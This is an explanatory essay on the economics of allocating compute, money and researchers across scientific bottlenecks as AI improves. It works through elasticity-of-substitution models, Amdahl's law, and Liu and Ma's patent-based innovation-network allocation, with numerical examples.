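# Allocating compute and research effort across scientific bottlenecks during transformative AI progress

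## What is being allocated, and what makes something a bottleneck?

Research allocation is the problem of how a society should divide its scientific effort among competing uses. Artificial intelligence has changed this problem by making some research tasks, such as writing code or searching the literature, fast and very cheap, while others, such as growing cells or building a telescope, remain slow and expensive. Progress then depends on the slow tasks, and a society that keeps putting money and talent into the fast ones will gain little.

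Economists often approach questions like this by imagining a planner who controls all of a society's resources and uses them to make its members as well off as possible. They use this planner as a standard for judging the ministries, foundations and companies that make the real decisions, each with narrower aims and only part of the resources.

### What the planner has to divide

Compute is processing capacity, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that keep them running. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a leading AI company's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. These uses share the same chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others. Capability research includes experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that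 are never released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). At all three companies in that study, the run that produces the finished model took less than half of research compute spending.

A planner would classify the compute used by a company's customers differently, separating research from consumption. For example, the compute a biologist rents to analyse proteins would count as research, but the compute used to write someone a poem would not.

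Compute can also stand in for people. In a later revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The figure depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a brain performs, but it suggests how much research could depend on how companies use their chips.

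Researchers' time is the older scarce resource. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports a survey in which scientists estimated that AI already saves them about seven hours a week. Some of that time goes to checking the AI's work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 46 percent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on checks. Planners also can't move researchers between fields as freely as chips, since a particle physicist doesn't become a useful immunologist just by being reassigned.

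Research also depends on laboratories and instruments. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, counts microscopes, centrifuges, particle accelerators and the buildings that house them as research inputs alongside AI. Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries. Much of the remaining third pays for structures and materials, which AI does not obviously replace, however capable it becomes. Robots can run some experiments, but James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says these are mostly in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

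The planner has three choices to make about these resources. The first is how to divide them among tasks within a field. A cancer institute, for example, can pay for more computer analysis of tumours or for more laboratory tests. The second is how to divide them among fields. The same chips could help improve battery materials, vaccines or the next AI model, and some fields supply tools to the rest. The third is how much society should put into research at all, rather than into improving people's lives now.

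### The marginal rule

One principle governs all three choices. At the best allocation, the last unit of a resource adds the same value in every use.

If the last thousand hours of chip time add more value in vaccine research than in battery research, moving a few hours from batteries to vaccines makes society better off. As hours move, the returns in vaccine research normally fall and those in battery research rise, and the planner stops when the two are equal. "Value" here includes everything the extra hours lead to later, such as a new instrument that speeds up other fields.

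Benjamin Jones derives a version of the rule for a laboratory with a fixed budget. The laboratory makes the most progress when the last dollar spent on each task yields the same amount of progress. Jones assumes that the laboratory's spending doesn't affect prices, which is reasonable for one laboratory. A planner who redirects a whole country's chips will change their price, and so has to consider what each chip would have achieved elsewhere.

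Sometimes the right amount to allocate to a use is zero. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which society divides its capital between robots that work alone and equipment for human workers. While robots are inefficient, even the first one would add less output than another piece of equipment, so all the capital should go to equipment. Once robots' efficiency passes a threshold, society should build some, dividing its capital so that an extra unit would add the same output in either use.

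A bottleneck is an input or field where a little more effort would raise overall progress much more than the same effort elsewhere. Being slow is not enough to make something a bottleneck. A five-year follow-up of patients takes five years regardless of funding, so it may hold up a whole field without being a good use of more money. A small budget is not enough either, and an input that already receives most of a field's money can still be the one that needs more.

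### Complements and substitutes

A shortage of one input does less harm when another can replace it. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is useful only with the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the scarcest input largely determines output.

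Suppose a field has two inputs, analysis at a level of 10 and experiments at a level of 1, and its progress is their harmonic mean. This is an average that leans towards the smaller number, and it corresponds to σ = 0.5. Progress is then 2 / (1/10 + 1/1), or about 1.82. Doubling analysis to 20 raises it to 1.90, a gain of about 5 percent, while doubling experiments to 2 raises it to 3.33, a gain of about 83 percent. With experiments still at 1, even infinite analysis would raise progress only to 2.

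Other kinds of average give quite different advice from the same starting point:

| How the inputs combine | σ | Gain from doubling analysis | Gain from doubling experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 91% | 9% |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 41% | 41% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 5% | 83% |
| Only the smaller input counts | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the harmonic case, a small addition to experiments raises progress a hundred times as much as an equal addition to analysis. If a unit of each requires the same resources, moving one unit from analysis to experiments raises progress by about 80 percent, and the planner should keep shifting resources until each has 5.5 units.

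Benjamin Jones thinks research is often like the harmonic mean. He cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the parameter separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The inputs were complements in every field, and the median field was close to the harmonic mean. That study looked at differences among people in teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. A simpler argument, which may be more persuasive, is that a computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that factor. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) uses the same example to show that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

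*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats compute as a perfect substitute for people within any task AI can do, but treats inputs across different tasks as complements. So even if AI can completely replace researchers at ninety-nine tasks out of a hundred, the last task can still hold up progress. This is easy to miss if we treat "AI" and "researchers" as the two inputs and ask whether one replaces the other.

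### The research production function

So far "progress" has been a single number at a single moment. To compare fields over years, a planner needs to know how effort turns into better technology, and how that changes as the technology advances. Economists use a formula called a research production function. A common version, which Tadepalli applies to AI research, is:

rate of change of A = δ × effort^λ × A^(1−β)

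A is the level of technology, which could be the efficiency of AI software or the productivity of a whole economy. Effort combines researchers, compute and instruments, as the earlier examples combined analysis and experiments. The two exponents are more interesting than the constant δ, which only sets the scale.

The duplication exponent, λ, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when effort rises by 1 percent. It falls below 1 when parallel teams repeat one another's work, or when each experiment has to wait for the previous one. Gan assumes λ is one half for compute in AI research, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. When λ is low, planners have reason to spread effort over more fields and more years.

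The difficulty exponent, β, measures how strongly each advance slows the next one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares this to an orchard, where pickers take the low-hanging fruit first and then need more and more effort to keep up the harvest. With β = 1, every doubling of technology halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces. A planner needs β to judge how soon a favoured field will stop being worth favouring.

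Dividing the first exponent by the second gives the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the whole economy. At that value, cumulative research effort must double three times, an eightfold increase, for technology to double once.

The value r = 1 matters most when the technology being improved is AI that does the research, because better software then acts like a larger research staff. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. That gain supplies more than enough effort for the next doubling, so progress can accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. If r is below 1, progress slows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the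 usual way to estimate which case applies is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research inputs behind them have grown. Tadepalli adds that acceleration also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold back everything else.

Knowing r is not enough to set a budget, though. Trammell and Korinek point out that economy-wide data can show the ratio of λ to β but not whether both are high or both low. Suppose both exponents are 0.9 in one field and 0.2 in another, so that r = 1 in each. A tenfold increase in effort today would make the first field move almost eight times as fast, but the second only about 1.6 times as fast. A crash programme might make sense in the first but would mostly waste money in the second.

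### Weighing later welfare against present consumption

Two more numbers describe the planner's preferences, which experiments can't measure. The first is the discount rate, ρ, which is how much less weight the planner gives to welfare for each year it is delayed. At 1 percent a year, welfare fifty years from now counts about 61 percent as much as welfare today. A higher ρ favours consumption now over research whose benefits come much later.

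The curvature of utility, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Research mostly benefits people who will be richer than those who pay for it, so its value depends on η. The saving condition that Trammell and Korinek use implies that an investment must return at least ρ, the rate of pure time preference, plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. With ρ at 1 percent and consumption growing by 2 percent a year, the required return is 3 percent if η is 1 and 5 percent if η is 2. If AI raised growth to 20 percent, the required returns would be 21 and 41 percent. Faster growth can therefore make the benefits of research less urgent even as it makes research more productive.

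### Transformative AI and the position in 2026

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress in some outcome ten times as fast. His benchmark is the Industrial Revolution, which raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. Trammell and Korinek use the term for AI that makes machines a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on their own. Jones's definition suits the allocation problem better because a planner can apply it one field at a time. A tenfold speed-up in software design need not speed up the economy by a similar amount, because slow sectors hold back fast ones, just as slow tasks hold back a field. Much smaller effects would still be valuable. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would multiply living standards about fifty times over 150 years.

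These questions are pressing in 2026 because AI now does much of the cognitive work in some fields while compute and physical experiments remain scarce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have transformed programming, and identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) observes that a check costs almost nothing in mathematics and program search, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Of the 637 scientists in a survey Hall describes, about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey used online panels, which may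 have drawn in too many heavy users of AI. Compute is scarce even though its supply is growing fast. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, yet the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60 percent over a similar period, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, in March to free computing power for other work.

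## Within one field, where should the research budget go as AI improves?

When AI makes some of a field's tasks cheap, most of the budget should usually go to the tasks that are still expensive. A dollar buys far more work on the cheap tasks, but if σ is below 1, a field that already has plenty of, for example, data analysis gains little from more of it, and the money does more good where work is scarce. Benjamin Jones models how much money should move and how much faster the field can then progress.

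### The model

Jones divides a field's research into many tasks. People can do all of them, while machines, which include AI but also microscopes and particle accelerators, can do only some. A task's unit cost is what a laboratory pays to get one unit of it done. For people this is the wage divided by output, and for machines it is the price of running them divided by output. A laboratory should give a task to a machine only if the machine's unit cost is lower, however capable the machine is.

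The laboratory has a fixed budget and can't affect prices. Its rate of progress is an average of the work on all the tasks, and σ determines what kind of average. The marginal rule then implies that:

work on a task ∝ (unit cost)^(−σ)

Spending is work multiplied by unit cost, so:

spending on a task ∝ (unit cost)^(1−σ)

With σ at 0.5, spending on a task is proportional to the square root of its unit cost. If AI makes one task a hundred times cheaper, the laboratory should do ten times as much of it and spend a tenth as much on it, relative to the other tasks.

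At σ = 1 the exponent is zero, and the budget split never changes. Above 1 the exponent is negative, and a larger share of the budget should go to the tasks AI improves. Jones considers only values below 1, so his results apply to fields whose tasks are complements.

### A worked example

A hypothetical laboratory has $10 million, σ = 0.5 and two equally large groups of tasks, data analysis and bench experiments, with the same unit cost. It spends $5 million on each. AI then cuts the cost of analysis a hundredfold.

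If the laboratory keeps spending $5 million each on experiments and analysis, it gets a hundred times as much analysis and the same number of experiments. Progress is the harmonic mean of 100 and 1, or 1.98 times the old rate. Under the square-root rule, it would spend about $9.1 million on experiments and $0.9 million on analysis. It would get 18 times as much analysis as before and 82 percent more experiments, and progress would rise to 3.3 times the old rate. Even free analysis could raise progress only fourfold, because the whole $10 million would buy just twice as many experiments.

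The same hundredfold price cut has very different effects at other values of σ:

| σ | Best share of budget for the cheap tasks | Progress if spending stays equal | Progress after reallocation | Ceiling if the cheap tasks become free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 9% | 2.0 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.67 | 18% | 3.3 times | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 10 times | none |
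| 2 | 99% | 30 times | 51 times | none |

In the first three rows, the cheap tasks should get between 1 and 18 percent of the budget, down from 50. So a planner who knows only that σ is well below 1 knows roughly how to divide the budget, though the size of the benefit is much less certain.

The example assumes that the laboratory can buy 82 percent more experiments at the old price. Jones defends fixed prices on the grounds that research is only about 3 percent of the economy. That argument holds for electricity or office space, but researchers are the main buyers of electron microscopes and laboratory mice. If every laboratory in a field shifted its budget in the same year, the prices of such goods would jump, and progress would rise by a factor of between 1.98 and 3.3 until suppliers caught up.

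### How far can smarter machines take a field?

Jones estimates the limits of AI's effect from actual research spending, about a third of which goes on things other than wages. If σ is 0.5 and everything in that third became infinitely productive, progress would rise by a factor of only 2.25.

The figure comes from two steps. First, the machine tasks stop slowing research down, which speeds progress by a factor of 1.5, or one divided by the two thirds of spending that AI hasn't touched. Then the money that used to be spent on the machine tasks goes to people's tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5.

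Better AI is unlikely to make a telescope or a laboratory building infinitely productive, though. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, five sixths of the original spending goes to tasks it doesn't do. Each step then contributes a factor of 1.2, and progress rises by a factor of 1.44.

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. The table applies the same two steps to that case, still with σ at 0.5 and infinitely capable machines:

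| Tasks that become free | Original spending on all other tasks | Progress if spending stays put | Progress after reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 3 times | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 times | 225 times |

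The third column is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program can run. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can become at most ten times as fast. More generally, if a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times as fast. Speeding up 40 percent of the work by a factor of 90 makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast.

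Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, applies this law to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address 90 percent of what slows down pure mathematics, which would make the field at most 10 times faster. For commercial aviation the guess is 30 percent, which would make it at most about 1.4 times faster, because engineers would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators.

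If these percentages were shares of spending, Jones's model would give limits of 100 for mathematics and about 2 for aviation. Jones's model gives the better estimate where money is the constraint, because money saved on the fast tasks can speed up the slow ones. An aircraft maker, for example, can use the savings to run more tests side by side. Amdahl's law is better where time is the constraint, as in a five-year medical follow-up that extra money can't shorten. Most experimental fields face both constraints.

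### Why breadth matters more than depth

AI can improve in depth, by getting better at tasks it already does, or in breadth, by taking on new ones. In Jones's model, making machines 1 percent more productive at their existing tasks speeds up progress by 1 percent times their share of spending, so a share of one third gives a third of a percent. As machines improve, their share of the best budget shrinks, so each further improvement in depth adds less to progress. In the worked example, analysis ends up with 9 percent of the budget, and another 1 percent improvement in it would add only 0.09 percent to progress.

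Having machines take on more tasks removes bottlenecks altogether. In Jones's main example, machines do half of all tasks with a third of the budget. If those machines became a million times as productive at their present tasks, progress would rise by a factor of no more than 2.25. If they became only ten times as productive but also took on 90 percent of the tasks people do, it would rise by a factor of about 14.

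Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself either. In this example, today's machines are only about four times as cost-effective as people, so extending them to every remaining task without improving them would speed up progress just 2.25 times.

Jones then asks what it would take to make a field progress ten times as fast. No matter how capable AI was, it would have to take over a little more than half of human research tasks. If it took over 60 percent, machines would also need to become about 100 times as productive, while at 80 percent a tenfold improvement would be enough.

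Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that telescopes and buildings improve along with AI. Suppose AI can't improve half of what non-wage spending buys. By the same formula, even infinitely capable AI would then have to take over about 78 percent of human tasks to make progress ten times as fast. Taking over 90 percent would make progress about 18 times as fast instead of 225, because equipment becomes the main bottleneck once AI does most of the human work.

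This suggests that a biology institute may gain more by spending its AI money on a clumsy robot that can handle mice than on a better version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Jones's model leaves out development costs, so the institute would still have to compare prices.

### How good is the evidence that σ is near 0.5?

The value of σ comes mainly from Jones's 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. Estimating σ requires observing how output changes as the inputs vary, and in that study the inputs were people. If σ is near 0.5, a strong colleague only partly makes up for a weak one.

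That estimate may not carry over to AI. Two scientists on a team may be hard to swap because each has spent years learning a different subject, but a scientist and an AI system trained on both literatures may be easier to swap. The estimate may also be too low for the long run, since laboratories can reorganise. According to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan compare AI in science to electricity in factories. Factory owners at first replaced steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned the factory floor.

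Jones also offers some simpler arguments. In many projects, one failed step ruins the whole project, as when a building collapses because of one bad joint, which suggests that σ is no higher than 1. Several fields have also seen enormous improvements in one task without a matching rise in overall progress. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in a published discussion of the paper, observes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people kept a large share of the important work. New tools can also create new tasks for people.

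This second argument is incomplete, since a huge improvement in a task may do little for a field simply because the task was a small part of the work. If a task had a weight of 1 percent in a field's progress, a millionfold improvement in it would speed up the field by only about 15 percent even at σ = 1. To learn much about σ from such cases, we would need to know how important each task was before it improved.

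A direct experiment would be better. PaperBench, which tests AI systems on replicating 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 small, individually graded tasks. Jones suggests that experimenters could vary the inputs to tasks like these and measure the effect on the final result. He also warns that most AI tests report a simple average of scores, which treats tasks as perfect substitutes. An AI system that does nine steps perfectly and fails the tenth scores 90 percent, but it completes no projects if every step is essential.

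The evidence suggests that σ is likely below 1 in most fields, but it does not establish that σ is 0.5, and the large multiples depend heavily on the exact value. If σ were 0.67, the limit of 225 would become about 3,400, and AI could make progress ten times as fast after taking over only about 30 percent of human tasks. The advice to move money towards the expensive tasks would stay the same.

### The case for large returns to intelligence

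Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more optimistic about biology. In a 2024 essay that Jones quotes, Amodei proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and looking for what else limits progress when intelligence is abundant. Jones's model is partly an attempt to measure this.

Amodei expects powerful AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

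The argument depends on how many tasks AI can do as well as how well it does them. Amodei thinks of AI as a virtual biologist that does everything a biologist does, rather than as a tool for analysing data. In Jones's terms, AI could then do most human tasks, and a tenfold speed-up would be possible even at σ = 0.5. The two therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Jones shows that genius-level AI achieves little if it can do only a minority of tasks, but Amodei doesn't expect AI to remain that limited.

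Whether Amodei is right about biology depends on how much of biology's budget goes to things that even a perfect virtual biologist would need, such as animals, reagents and patients' time. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up requires these to make up less than about 32 percent of current spending. It also requires that biologists can use the freed money to run more experiments at once. Amodei accepts that factors other than intelligence eventually limit the rate of progress, but expects them to still allow a tenfold gain. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the heads of AI companies have reasons to sound optimistic because they are raising money from investors. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence.

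### Better ideas can save experiments

AI can also ease an experimental bottleneck by choosing better experiments, even if the laboratory itself doesn't change. *AI in Science* illustrates this with a model of research in four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. In its main example, a team is looking for a small molecule that will bind to a faulty protein. The team's output per scientist is the product of four numbers: the chance of finding a question, the chance of finding a workable idea, the chance that a test of a suggested molecule succeeds, and the number of tests each scientist can run.

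If AI raises a test's chance of success from one in a hundred to one in ten, the team needs about ten tests per discovery instead of about a hundred. The same laboratory and staff can then make discoveries ten times as fast. A model that treats design and testing as separate tasks with a fixed σ of 0.5 would miss much of this gain.

Output is the product of the stages, so doubling any one of them doubles output, just as with σ = 1. Agrawal and colleagues nonetheless describe testing and clinical validation as likely bottlenecks. Their equations can support this because the first three numbers in the product are probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Once AI picks the right molecule every time, the team can go faster only by testing faster. Better design should therefore bring large gains while most tests still fail, and much smaller gains after that.

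Some laboratories have already shifted their staffing in the direction Jones's rule suggests. Agrawal and colleagues cite Cavalli (2024), who found that after AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions.

Left to themselves, though, scientists may move the other way. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI in materials science to draw workers into designing new materials, leaving too few to make them. They also cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics in AI-assisted research was also about 5 percent narrower. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the study doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference. But if scientists advance their careers faster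 by doing work that AI makes easy, a planner may have to pay extra for slow bench work.

Some laboratories still need to spend more on AI before they move money away from analysis, because their analysis has not yet become cheap. Agrawal and colleagues describe research by Trišović and colleagues which found that, in 2024, the median model scientists adopted was 26 times smaller than the median model developers released. Limited computing power or expertise may be the reason. Where analysis is still slow because nobody has learned to use the available tools, training and compute are a good use of additional money.

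### Mathematics and experimental science in 2026

Mathematicians can check their results far more easily than experimental scientists can. They can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Duraisamy notes that some proofs take only milliseconds to check. This suits AI, which can try many proofs and keep the ones that work. Agrawal and colleagues describe an early example, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solves competition-level problems and produces proofs that a computer can verify.

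Experimental fields have no check as quick as this. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystals and identified 380,000 promising ones, but chemists still have to make a material to learn whether it is useful. In another project that Agrawal and colleagues describe, scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to help search for materials that could remove carbon dioxide from the air. Critics objected that the leading candidates would not bind it well. One of the paper's authors replied that the team had been trying out methods rather than trying to identify new materials conclusively. Drugs take longer still, because promising molecules must go through synthesis, animal studies and human trials.

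The contrast fits Jones's model well. In September 2025 he wrote that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but might help only modestly in drug development and particle physics. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and Lean has made proofs easy to check, so AI could take on nearly every step from idea to verified proof.

Even so, the model can't predict when AI will be able to do each step, because it takes AI's abilities as given. In March 2026 Agrawal and colleagues grouped mathematics and theoretical physics as fields where AI struggled with the deepest insights, but such judgements can go out of date quickly. They report that in early 2024 top models struggled to score above 9 percent on ARC-AGI, a test made of visual puzzles, and that OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 percent by the end of that year. Estimates of which tasks AI can do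 may not last as long as a normal research grant, so funders who rely on them should expect to revise their budgets often.

How much AI can speed up mathematics also depends on what mathematics is for. If the aim is to establish which statements are true, a verified proof is enough. If the aim is for people to understand why they are true, somebody still has to turn a computer-checked proof into an argument people can follow. Choosing worthwhile problems matters too. If understanding is the aim, Jones's rule would move money in mathematics towards explanation and teaching as proofs become cheaper.

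### Bottlenecks across the economy

Even when a field escapes its own bottlenecks, slower sectors can limit what the economy gains from it. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck", and the earlier arithmetic applies here. Suppose half of the economy became a hundred times as productive while the other half stood still, with σ between them at 0.5. Total output would rise to 3.3 times its original level after workers and capital had moved to the slow half, and it could never exceed four times that level, however productive the fast half became. The limit takes time to show up because the fast half at first still accounts for much of the economy's value and pulls average growth up. Its share then shrinks as its products become cheap.

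Agrawal and colleagues cite a simulation by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which these effects last for decades. Automation eventually accelerates growth, but output is only 4 percent above its previous path after 20 years and 19 percent above after 40. Charles Jones and Tonetti, like Benjamin Jones, assume that tasks are complements, so a much higher σ would bring the gains sooner.

Health may have its own double bottleneck. The failure of any one of several organs can kill a person. If AI sped up cancer research a hundredfold but not research on dementia and heart disease, many people saved from cancer would die of those diseases instead. To lengthen lives by decades, a planner would have to speed up research on all these diseases.

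## How should effort be divided among fields that build on one another?

Cancer researchers rely on microscopes that physicists designed and statistical methods that mathematicians developed, so money spent on optics can help save patients. Economists call the benefits that one field's work brings to another spillovers. A planner who counted only each field's direct benefits to the public would spend too little on the fields that supply others with tools and methods.

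Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, calculate how much more effort those fields should get. They combine a model of economic growth with a map of citations between technologies, drawn from tens of millions of patents.

### How knowledge flows between fields

In the model, every field has a stock of knowledge, and society divides a fixed number of scientists among the fields. A field's discoveries depend on how many scientists it has and how much knowledge they can draw on, including knowledge from other fields.

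An innovation network describes how heavily research in each field draws on knowledge from every other field. Liu and Ma write it as a table of weights, Ω, with one row per field. If medicine's row has a weight of 0.5 on instruments, then 1 percent more knowledge about instruments makes medical researchers 0.5 percent more productive. The weights in each row, including the field's weight on its own past work, add to 1.

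Discoveries then add to the field's knowledge:

growth rate of a field's knowledge = κ × ln(new discoveries / existing knowledge)

The logarithm gives each field diminishing returns, so going from 100 scientists to 200 adds as much to a field's growth as going from 200 to 400. Dividing by existing knowledge makes further progress harder in a field that is ahead of the others. The spillover speed κ (λ in the original paper) sets how quickly today's discoveries become knowledge that other scientists can use.

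Consumers divide their spending among the fields' products in fixed proportions, b. Their utility is logarithmic (η = 1), so the planner discounts a future 1 percent rise in consumption only because it comes later.

### The best allocation

The planner should give each field a share γ of the scientists, where:

γ′ ∝ b′ (I − Ω / (1 + ρ/κ))^(−1)

I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1, and the shares are scaled to add up to 1. The formula is easier to read as a series:

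γ′ ∝ b′ + b′Ω / (1 + ρ/κ) + b′Ω² / (1 + ρ/κ)² + …

The term b′ is each field's direct value to consumers. The term with Ω is the help each field gives to researchers in the fields consumers buy from. The term with Ω² is the help it gives to the fields that help those fields, and the series continues in the same way.

Each round counts 1 / (1 + ρ/κ) times as much as the one before, because spillovers take time and the planner discounts later benefits. Liu and Ma set ρ at 5 percent and κ at 0.17. At those values, direct benefits get about 23 percent of the total weight and spillovers the other 77 percent.

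A very patient planner, with ρ close to zero, gives distant rounds almost as much weight as early ones. The best share for each field then approaches what Liu and Ma call its innovation centrality, which is high if many fields draw on it, especially fields that are central themselves. Dividing scientists in proportion to innovation centrality also gives the fastest long-run growth. A very impatient planner ignores spillovers and divides scientists the way consumers divide their spending. Patient planners should therefore put more into basic science than impatient ones, who should put more into consumer goods such as textiles and food.

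In a simple market version of the model, companies do research only for the profits on their own products. They therefore divide scientists in proportion to b, as the very impatient planner does, however patient the public is. If citizens care about the future, the government has a reason to subsidise central fields.

Few governments control all of a country's research, but the formula still helps those that control some of it. Liu and Ma show that a planner in charge of only a few fields should keep the ratios among them the same as in the best allocation for the whole country. If the best national shares are 20 percent for chips and 10 percent for optics, a ministry that funds only those two fields should spend twice as much on chips as on optics.

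### A two-field example

Suppose consumers value only medicine. Instrument researchers put a weight of 0.8 on their own field's knowledge and 0.2 on medicine's, while medical researchers put 0.5 on each. The formula then gives instruments a share of:

0.5 / (ρ/κ + 0.7)

Instruments get nothing in the direct term because nobody consumes them. Their share is 50 percent of the first round of spillovers, 65 percent of the second and about 70 percent of the third, and it settles at about 71 percent in later rounds. The best share for instruments is a weighted average over all the rounds, with more weight on the early ones when impatience is greater.

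| ρ/κ | Weight on direct value | Instruments' share | Medicine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.29 | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 83% | 9% | 91% |

The middle row uses Liu and Ma's values. Half of all scientists should work on instruments even though consumers never buy one.

The benefits of reallocating scientists take years to appear. If a planner raised the share of scientists working on instruments from 20 to 50 percent, medicine would lose more than a third of its researchers and slow down at first. With Liu and Ma's parameters, consumption would be about 1.2 percent lower after five years than without the change, catch up after about 12 years, and be about 8 percent higher after 30. Counting both the early losses and the later gains, the change is worth as much as a permanent 4.7 percent rise in consumption,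 but a minister who expects to be in office for five years would see only the losses.

Most of the benefit comes from ending severe neglect of a field, so the planner doesn't need to get the share exactly right. If 40 percent of scientists already worked on instruments, raising this to 50 percent would be worth only about 0.4 percent of consumption.

### Could AI speed up spillovers?

The best shares depend on ρ and κ only through their ratio, so faster spillovers change the shares in the same way as greater patience. Doubling κ has the same effect as halving ρ. In the example, doubling κ would raise the instruments' share from 50 to 59 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 69 percent.

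AI may well increase κ, though this is an inference, since Liu and Ma don't study AI. A chemist might take years to come across a useful method from statistics, while an AI system that has read both literatures could suggest it the same day. But someone also has to build and test new instruments and train people to use them, and AI will probably speed up these steps less.

If AI also makes the economy grow much faster, the shares could move the other way. Growth doesn't affect them when η is 1, but when η is 2, each extra 1 percent of consumption matters less to people who are already much richer. At 20 percent growth, the planner would then discount later percentage gains at roughly 25 percent a year instead of 5. With κ still at 0.17, the instruments' share would fall to about 23 percent. So whether AI progress should shift money toward central fields or consumer-facing ones depends on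 η and on how much AI speeds up spillovers.

### What the patent data show

Liu and Ma set the network's weights using the citations in more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent offices, sorted into 131 technology classes. If 10 percent of the citations in medical patents go to computing patents, medicine's weight on computing is 0.1. They estimate κ from how quickly a field's patents stop helping the fields that cite it, an effect that halves in about four years.

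The most central classes include medical science, computing, semiconductors and electronic communication. For the fastest growth, the most central class should get about ten times as much research as the 20th and about 30 times as much as the 50th. The best allocation for the United States is less extreme because it also accounts for what the economy produces now, but it still gives ten of the 131 classes about a third of the country's research spending.

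Actual US spending in 2010–2014 was closer to this than you would expect if companies ignored spillovers. On average, the classes that should have received more did receive more, possibly because some companies work in many fields. When IBM or Samsung makes a discovery in one field, its researchers in other fields can use it, so the company has some reason to take spillovers into account. Liu and Ma find that countries where the top 10 percent of innovating firms hold a larger share of patents tend to divide their research better. This is only a correlation across a small number of countries, and they present it as a conjecture.

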